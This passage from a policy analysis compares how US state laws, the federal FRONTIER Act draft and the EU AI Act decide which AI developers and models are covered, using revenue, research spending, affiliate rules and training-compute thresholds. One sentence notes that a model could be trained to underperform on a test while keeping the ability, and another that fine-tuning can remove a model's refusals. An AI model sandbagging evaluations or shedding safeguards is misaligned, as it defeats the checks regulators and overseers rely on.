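New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities, and a public research computing consortium called Empire AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Otherwise the three laws use the same cutoffs. This is convenient for companies, but one state's law does not fill the gaps in another's. A developer with $400 million in revenue is exempt from the fullest duties under all three.

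Illinois adds the only mandatory audit, but companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from that too. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law requires, including following its own risk framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Even so, an auditor with access to the unredacted documents could check whether a company's published claims matched its records, which no one does at smaller developers.

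### Whether revenue tracks danger

Supporters of the revenue line assume that the biggest companies build the most dangerous models. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, writes that the line puts the heaviest burdens on "the most powerful and potentially highest-risk players". The assumption fit the industry reasonably well when SB 53 passed, because training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is very expensive and most of the companies that could afford it had large businesses. Companies with high sales also tend to have many users, so a flaw in one of their models can do more damage before anyone notices it.

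Company size is only loosely linked to risk, however. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, points out that a model trained with 10^26 operations is not safer because a lean start-up built it. Its author thinks the risks are small and the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, but argues that legislators who do believe in the risks have no principled reason to exempt a developer because its revenue is low.

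A revenue test can miss a serious laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 with the stated plan of selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025. If the company trained a model above the compute line, it could still fall into SB 53's lower tier, even though it could be among the best-funded AI laboratories in the world. The public would then get very little information about it from a law meant to reveal dangerous capabilities early. There is no public evidence that the company has trained such a model or that its work is dangerous.

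Companies that do sell things can also be exempt, though for a shorter time, because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned nothing in 2026, launched a popular model in February 2027 and took in $2 billion by December would not become a large developer until January 2028. In the meantime, it could release several models without publishing risk assessments. Growth this fast used to be rare, but it is less so in AI.

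A revenue threshold can also cover companies that pose little danger. SB 53 counts all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI. Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. A bank that trained a mediocre model above the compute threshold would need a full risk framework, while a start-up with a much better model and $100 million in sales would not.

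Few companies are likely to be in the bank's position, because they would have to train a frontier model and most will license one instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. False alarms may become more common as that number grows, but for now the misses are the bigger concern.

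### Counting research spending

A test based on research spending would cover a laboratory that has money but no customers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for such a test in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They call their approach entity-based regulation because the rules apply to a company as a whole instead of to each model it trains. They suggest $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development as an example of a threshold.

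Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument partly on how companies build AI. A developer makes many models, reuses parts of them and uses some only internally, so a rule that applies only once a particular model is finished can take effect too late. Many practices that matter for safety are also company-wide, such as how well the company guards its weights and whether its staff can raise concerns. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a threshold based on one model's training can go out of date as techniques change, whereas a company at the frontier will probably keep spending heavily whichever technique it uses. A company that spends $1 billion on research can also afford to write a safety plan.

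Spending is still a proxy, since it measures a company's effort more than its results. A developer that copies its rivals' methods or pays lower salaries may reach the same capability for much less. A spending test would cover Safe Superintelligence if it spent enough, but it would miss a developer that built an equally dangerous model for less than the threshold.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover a developer with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Because only AI revenue counts, a bank's income from loans and mortgages would not bring it under the rules. The spending threshold would cover a laboratory that has no sales but spends enough on research, which solves much of the problem with measuring revenue alone.

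Anthropic's critics see its support for regulation as self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to hold back competitors. He also blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The scope of the June framework is a fair test of his accusation, although he made it before the framework existed.

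The complaint about start-ups does not fit the thresholds well. A company with $20 million in AI revenue and a $50 million research budget is far below both thresholds, while Anthropic is above them. The only start-ups covered would be those able to spend $1 billion on research. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a challenger that had just crossed a threshold would have to produce the same documents as Anthropic with far less revenue to pay for them. The framework could therefore burden Anthropic's closest rivals while sparing small start-ups entirely. The size of that burden would depend on compliance costs.

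### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses tiers based on revenue and spending together. A June 2026 discussion draft had kept the $500 million revenue threshold for its strictest duties, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors replaced that threshold with the tiers before introducing the bill in July. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, said this would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

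The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). All three tiers first require a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and each tier also includes the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Financial test over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Risk framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
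| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The outside organisation at the top tier would have a harder job than Illinois's auditors, because it would have to judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate as well as whether the company had carried them out. The bill defines adequate measures as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk.

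The financial test for a large developer requires a company to meet both a spending condition and a revenue condition. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and earned nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which is true of most companies the sponsors probably had in mind, but for a company without a product, the tier depends on revenue instead. Changing "and" to "or" would fix this, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years. Congress could avoid that by keeping only the spending condition.

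The bill narrows the gap. Its revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's, so a laboratory would cross it soon after launching a successful product. The test is applied each month to the previous 36 months, which removes most of the delay that California's calendar-year test creates. A developer would then have 90 days to comply, or until a year after enactment, whichever is later.

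It is also tougher than SB 53 on developers in the lowest tier. They could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, if they failed to publish a model report or report an incident. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's revenue. This would give the government some power over a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence if it trained a large enough model. But officials would need to know about the danger first, and a laboratory in the lowest tier would not have to send them regular summaries of its internal risks.

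The FRONTIER Act would be weaker than California's SB 53 for some companies. For example, a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that has spent $900 million on AI in three years is a large developer under SB 53 but would not be one under the FRONTIER Act. Because the July text would also override SB 53, this company would no longer need a risk framework unless Trahan's planned rewrite restored that duty.

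Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. If cheaper training let smaller companies develop dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

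Counting spending also raises practical problems. The bill includes money that companies pay or owe for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however they record it. A company therefore cannot avoid the stricter tier by recording research as a long-term investment. It is less clear how to count free computing time from an investor, or the salary of an engineer who spends half the week on AI. And because security and evaluation count, a company just below $1 billion would move closer to the stricter tier by spending more on safety. This effect is probably small, but Congress could remove it by excluding those costs.

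### Seven developers under three tests

The table applies the financial tests to seven developers. It assumes that each has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, which is not established for most of them, so it shows only the effect of revenue and spending. Xiaomi's revenue figure comes from its annual results, and Z.ai's figures come from the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Large under SB 53? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
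|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Above $500 million | Above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | None known | Unknown; raised about $3 billion by April 2025 | No | Yes, if it spends $1 billion | No |
| Mistral (France) | Unknown for 2025 | Unknown; raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xiaomi (China) | About $50 billion in 2024 | Unknown | Yes | Depends on AI revenue and spending | Depends on AI spending |
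| Z.ai (China) | About $43 million in 2024 | About $300 million on research in 2024 | No | No | Close to the line |
| DeepSeek (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on affiliates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The three tests differ most in how they classify Safe Superintelligence and Xiaomi. SB 53 would put Xiaomi in its top tier because the company sells phones, home appliances and cars, while Safe Superintelligence, which only does AI research, would stay in the lower tier. Only Anthropic's framework could fully cover Safe Superintelligence before the company has sold anything.

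A company can be a serious AI developer long before it has much revenue. In 2024, Z.ai spent about seven times its revenue on research, and that revenue was less than a tenth of California's threshold. Three years of research at the 2024 rate would cost roughly $900 million, just short of the FRONTIER Act's spending condition, so Z.ai would meet that condition with even modest growth in spending.

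It can be hard for outsiders to check whether a private developer is below SB 53's revenue threshold. Listed companies have to publish their revenue, but private ones often do not, and SB 53 does not require developers to prove that they are below the threshold. Under the statute, the Department of Technology must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes. Revenue is easier to verify than AI spending, which even listed companies rarely report separately. Legislators could make either test easier to check by requiring every frontier developer to register and declare whether it is above or below the threshold.

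### Shell companies and affiliates

A company with $10 billion in sales could set up a subsidiary that trains its models and sells nothing. If a revenue test applied only to the subsidiary's accounts, the group would avoid the law's fullest duties.

SB 53 prevents this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The parent's $10 billion therefore counts, however many holding companies separate it from the developer. An earlier version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition.

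DeepSeek could be a large developer under SB 53 even if it had sold very little, provided that it trained a model above the compute threshold. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work. Because the two firms are under common control, High-Flyer's fees would count towards DeepSeek's $500 million revenue threshold, even though they have nothing to do with AI.

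The clause depends on control, which the statute does not define, and this leaves several arrangements open:

- **Investors.** A technology company might own 30 per cent of a laboratory and supply all its computing power. Unless a court decided that this amounted to control, the investor's revenue would not count.
- **Contract partners.** A large company could pay an independent laboratory to train a model and then take an exclusive licence to it. Out of Control warns that size thresholds can favour big buyers who outsource regulated work to exempt firms. SB 53 also covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and a court might apply those words to the buyer.
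- **Spin-offs.** A parent could sell its AI laboratory to new owners and keep buying its models. Once the parent gave up control, its revenue would stop counting in later years. The statute does not say what happens in the year of the sale.

These arrangements are not necessarily evasion. Laboratories take minority investors because they need money, and companies outsource work for many reasons. A law that counted every investor's revenue would put almost any start-up with a rich backer into the top tier, which the exemption was meant to avoid. Illinois's earlier text takes a middle course by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert. The state could therefore argue that a company and its contractor had trained a model together, but it would have to prove that they were coordinating. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's instruction to courts to look past corporate formalities.

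The affiliate clause in the federal FRONTIER Act appears to contain a drafting mistake. California's clause covers control "directly or indirectly", but the federal clause covers only control "through an intermediary", whether one entity controls the other or both are under common control. Under a literal reading, a parent that owned its AI laboratory directly would not be an affiliate, but one that owned it through a holding company would be. A laboratory with no sales of its own could then stay in the lowest tier even if its parent were very rich. A court might reject this reading because the result makes no sense, but Congress could avoid the argument by copying California's wording.

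Ownership records could help regulators spot a corporate group that hides its common ownership. New York requires privately owned large developers to list anyone who holds 5 per cent or more, according to AI Law Wiki, and the FRONTIER Act would also make them list such owners from the previous five years. But only large developers have to file, so the register would omit shell companies that stay below the size threshold, for which the information would be most useful. Requiring every frontier developer to name its main owners would close that gap at little cost.

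There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer using a shell company to stay below one of these revenue thresholds. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because SB 53 only took effect in January 2026 and the other two laws had not taken effect by the end of that year. But the incentive is also weak, because the affiliate clause blocks the simplest way of doing this, and a large company would be taking a legal and public risk to avoid publishing documents that many developers already publish voluntarily. The incentive would grow if the fullest duties came to include expensive audits or limits on release. For now, a more realistic concern is an independent laboratory with plenty of money and few sales, which would be exempt without any restructuring.

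### Developers outside the United States

The state laws do not exempt foreign companies. SB 53 does not distinguish by country, and its revenue test counts worldwide sales. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major frontier developer. A Chinese company above both the compute and revenue thresholds would face the same framework and risk assessment requirements as Anthropic.

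California could have trouble making a large foreign developer comply with SB 53. The Attorney General could sue a developer that failed to publish the required documents, and a court would probably hear the case if the company sold its service to Californians. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives the state no power to order a model off the market. If the company had an American office, bank account or paying customers, the state could try to collect the fine from those. If it had none of these, the state would need help from a foreign court, and courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines.

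Requiring registration gives a state slightly more leverage. Under the Illinois text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. A foreign developer that wanted to sell to Illinois businesses would have a reason to file, since they might not want to depend on a supplier that was breaking the law.

This pressure is weakest when a foreign developer publishes its weights. American companies can download the model and run it on their own servers without paying the developer anything. They are not frontier developers, because they only host or build on somebody else's model. Suppose a Chinese company released an open-weight model above both thresholds and ignored all three states' laws. An American cloud company could sell access to it in California, and nobody against whom the state could practically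 enforce its law would owe a risk assessment.

A state could respond by putting a duty on the host, which none of the three laws does. It could, for example, require large cloud companies to check that a frontier model's developer has published the required documents before they offer the model to customers. This would cover businesses with offices and assets in the United States, but not private downloads. It would also make some foreign models harder to get for the start-ups that rely on them.

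The federal government is in a stronger position because it controls foreign trade and can act nationwide. The FRONTIER Act covers entities that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", and its emergency orders carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to Trahan's office. An order could stop a foreign company from offering a hosted service to Americans, but it would not affect downloaded copies, and a company with no American business might ignore it.

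## Compute thresholds and dangerous models trained below them

The revenue tests in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act matter only for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company below that threshold has no obligations under any of these laws, however much it earns and whatever its model can do. In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally has to document the model but not test it for dangerous abilities. These two compute thresholds exempt far more models than the rules on openness or revenue do.

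### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test, because a large training run costs millions of dollars and companies plan it carefully. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for relying on compute, including this one and the link between compute and capability.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, but halving its compute would produce a weaker model unless its training methods also improved. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing time a customer used without seeing the model's design. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70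 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price for chips.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

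Compute is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. Training with more of it usually lowers a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that lower loss doesn't always mean more capability, and that more capability doesn't always mean more risk.

Nobody knew in 2023 how much compute a dangerous model would need. President Biden's executive order that October set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no developer had officially reported reaching by July 2024, so it was meant for future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered a handful of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three states adopted its threshold.

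### Estimating a model's compute

The earlier estimate for DeepSeek's R1 came from a simple formula:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

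Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, the 2024 model on which R1 is based, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also discloses enough to estimate the training compute of two newer models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4-Pro, one of the leading open models of the first half of 2026, and the smaller V4-Flash.

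| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |

V4-Pro used about a tenth of the training compute needed to reach California's threshold. Putting its total parameter count of 1.6 trillion into the formula would wrongly give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold.

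The estimate does not show whether V4-Pro exceeds the EU's threshold, because the formula is approximate and the figures cover only pre-training, the long first stage. DeepSeek then trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and combined them into one. If the later training that counts under the AI Act used more than about 3 per cent as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro is over the threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning compute at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute for most models. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent.

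Regulators would struggle to check the compute figure a developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to do so. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing an estimate based on a model's size and data with one based on the chips that trained it. A large gap between the two estimates would give officials a reason to ask questions. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of them for a week.

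### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, such as better model designs and cleaner data. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 / r^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when r^t equals ten, which happens after

t = ln 10 / ln r years.

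After that time, a developer could build the same capability with a tenth of the compute that brings it under SB 53.

Estimates of r vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency often doubles every 16 months, the rate OpenAI found in 2020 for image-recognition models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, has published estimates of r from roughly 16 to 60.

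| Source | Yearly fall (r) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7 | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6 | 15 months |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60 | 7 months |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. The later estimates use scores on tests of ability, which also rise when developers improve the training that follows pre-training. MIRI's figures measure how little compute later models need to match a score that a leading model has already reached. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of existing models, so catching up is faster than making the original advance. The highest estimates are also the least certain, because they rely on few models over a short period.

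The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold because the worry is that an exempt developer will match what only covered developers could build before. But the slower rates are also a problem. At r = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need only 10^25 by early 2028.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to pre-train than its V3 model. But DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base version beats the base version of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most of the company's internal tests.

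### Whether to raise or lower the line

A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models over time. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models grows about fourfold a year, while the amount a dollar buys doubles about every two years. By the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to be above 10^25, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that the duties would apply to only about five to 15 providers. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

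*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had not committed to a change by April. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. DeepSeek's example is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the number of models probably above it is a reason to raise it.

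Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold that applies this definition should rise as those models grow. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

However, a model that could help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when better models exist. If the threshold rose fourfold a year while the compute needed to train such a model fell threefold, the ratio between them would grow twelvefold a year. A model that needed exactly the threshold amount of compute at the start would need only a tenth of the threshold after 11 months. Raising the threshold is safe only if society's defences improve quickly enough, or if the models below it turn out to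 be less dangerous than lawmakers feared. Heim and Koessler consider both possible.

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would extend the law to many start-ups and some universities. At r = 3, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and on Heim and Koessler's figures, the computing for a model at that level costs about $2.6 million. David Sacks's complaint about the burden on start-ups would then be stronger. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing training compute as the measure, as well as for changing the threshold.

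### Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating all its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing models can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP without a teacher. The EU would presume that the larger training run produced a model with systemic risk, but would not presume this of the student.

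The counting rules only partly deal with this. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which would cover producing the teacher's outputs. Whether the teacher's own training should count is less clear, since many students can learn from one teacher and a student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest accounting for the compute saved in the student's total. This would make the total better reflect the model's ability, but it would replace a figure the developer can measure with a rough estimate.

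Whether V4-Pro exceeds 10^25 might depend on such details, because DeepSeek used its specialist models as teachers for the final one. Erben and colleagues propose that developers by default count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. DeepSeek could argue that training the specialists contributed only indirectly.

Testing a teacher model gives officials some warning about its students. If the developer found that the teacher could help with a cyberattack, officials would have reason to suspect that a capable student model could too. But a student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to test the student.

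### Compute spent when a model runs

A model can also improve its answers by working on them for longer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they reply, and a user can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. Both methods use more compute at run time but add nothing to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined existing compute-threshold rules and found that none imposes duties based on run-time compute.

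Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more run-time compute than is normally efficient can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks, if the user paid far more for each answer. That cost rules out most everyday uses, but an attacker may need only a few good answers.

DeepSeek's results suggest that extra run-time compute can only partly substitute for training compute. The company reports that V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of the training compute of V4-Pro, does about as well on reasoning tests when it is allowed to reason for longer. It still does worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex multi-step tasks. If other models follow this pattern, extra run-time compute may help more with work that depends on reasoning, such as finding flaws in software, than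 with work that depends on obscure facts.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes an approximate score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in either would raise the score by the same amount. A regulator could apply this score to a hosted service that caps how long the model works on each answer. It would be much harder to apply to an open-weight model, because each user decides how much run-time compute to use, and the developer cannot know that amount before release.

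### Biological models that need little training

Some AI models do only one kind of scientific work, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. A tool trained with 10^23 FLOP is at one hundredth of the EU's threshold and one thousandth of California's.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, covers 57 leading tools. It rates 13 of them in the highest category for potential misuse, and eight of those were fully open. The ratings are judgements about what a tool could contribute to an attack, and don't show that anyone has made a weapon with one. An attacker may also need considerable expertise and a laboratory to benefit from a tool.

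Lowering the general thresholds would not bring most of these tools under oversight, because the laws cover general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to simulate physical systems falls outside the rules, and the same reasoning would exclude a narrow protein model. SB 53 likewise covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for general use. Yet SB 53 was written partly to prevent models from giving expert-level help with biological weapons. If a narrow tool substantially increased its users' ability to make such weapons, its exemption would be a loophole that changing the 10^26 threshold could not close.

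Biden's executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one model met it. Heim and Koessler were unsure that such a threshold made sense. The link between compute and capability is less well established in biology, where the quality of the data matters more. And at the prices they used, that much compute costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A threshold at that level would cover a lot of harmless research and could still miss a small, dangerous model trained on unusually good data.

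### How the laws count modified models

SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the model's training total. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, making it a frontier model. The EU also treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's development, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU guidelines.

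Companies that modify someone else's model face lighter rules. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that fine-tunes a very large open model would normally have no duties under it. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

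Suppose a start-up uses 10^24 FLOP to modify an open model. If it starts with V4-Flash, the limit is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the start-up becomes a provider. If it starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the start-up is exempt. It could use ten times as much compute to modify Llama, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and still be exempt.

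The one-third rule therefore allows the most additional training on the largest models, which the Act treats as most likely to be dangerous. A fixed limit, like the one in SB 1047, would avoid this. SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a model above the bill's compute threshold with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million.

The EU's limit is also high given the evidence on fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. They recommended that the US count any fine-tuning above 15 per cent, less than half the EU's limit. A lower limit would still miss small changes with large effects, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Covering those changes would require an extremely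 low limit, which would also cover thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary work.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, as described earlier, and would test each model to decide which safeguards it needs. The EU similarly requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, to assess their risks even if no one has shown that they do harm.

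Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the developer's extra duties for that model end. This procedure is a good answer to complaints that the compute threshold flags models that aren't dangerous. California's SB 53 has no such procedure.

When a compute threshold determines which models are tested, better tests can clear harmless models above it but can't catch dangerous models below it. In the earlier example of 100 models, perfect tests would clear all six harmless models above 10^26 FLOP, but the four dangerous ones below it would remain untested. Catching more of them would require lowering the threshold or selecting models for testing in some other way.

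A compute threshold used as a filter should therefore be set low, and the first requirement for models above it should be light. Heim and Koessler advise pairing crude measures with lighter requirements and reserving higher thresholds for stricter ones. The EU and California do the reverse. California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, a lighter burden than the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, but its threshold is ten times higher. California could require a short notice or basic test results at a lower threshold and keep 10^26 for its other requirements.

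Heim and Koessler expected compute to become less reliable only gradually. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements. If efficiency triples each year (r = 3), those gains alone would use up that margin in 25 months. At r = 60, they would use it up in seven months.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study with Erben and Negele, which found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. This time they recommended counting training done after pre-training too. They still considered compute the best measure available before release, but said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. If expert advice can change within a year, a threshold fixed in a statute needs more than an occasional review.

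The Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold helps only if someone first notices that a model is dangerous. The only way to find out how many dangerous models the threshold misses is to test some of the models below it.

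## How capable the exempt models are

Governments and research groups have tested several of the exempt models. Most of the leading ones come from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish the weights of their main models. The American review framework excludes these models because they are open. Z.ai also earned only $105 million in 2025, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so it would not be subject to SB 53's fullest duties in 2026.

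Exempt models can be capable despite their low training compute. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on an index of general capability and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released six and a half months earlier, scores 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 is below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds, and Grok 4 is above both unless Epoch's estimate, which it labels speculative, is badly wrong.

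### How Epoch calculates the lag

A lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. Its length depends on which tests are used and what counts as a match.

Epoch found that the best open model was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open model.

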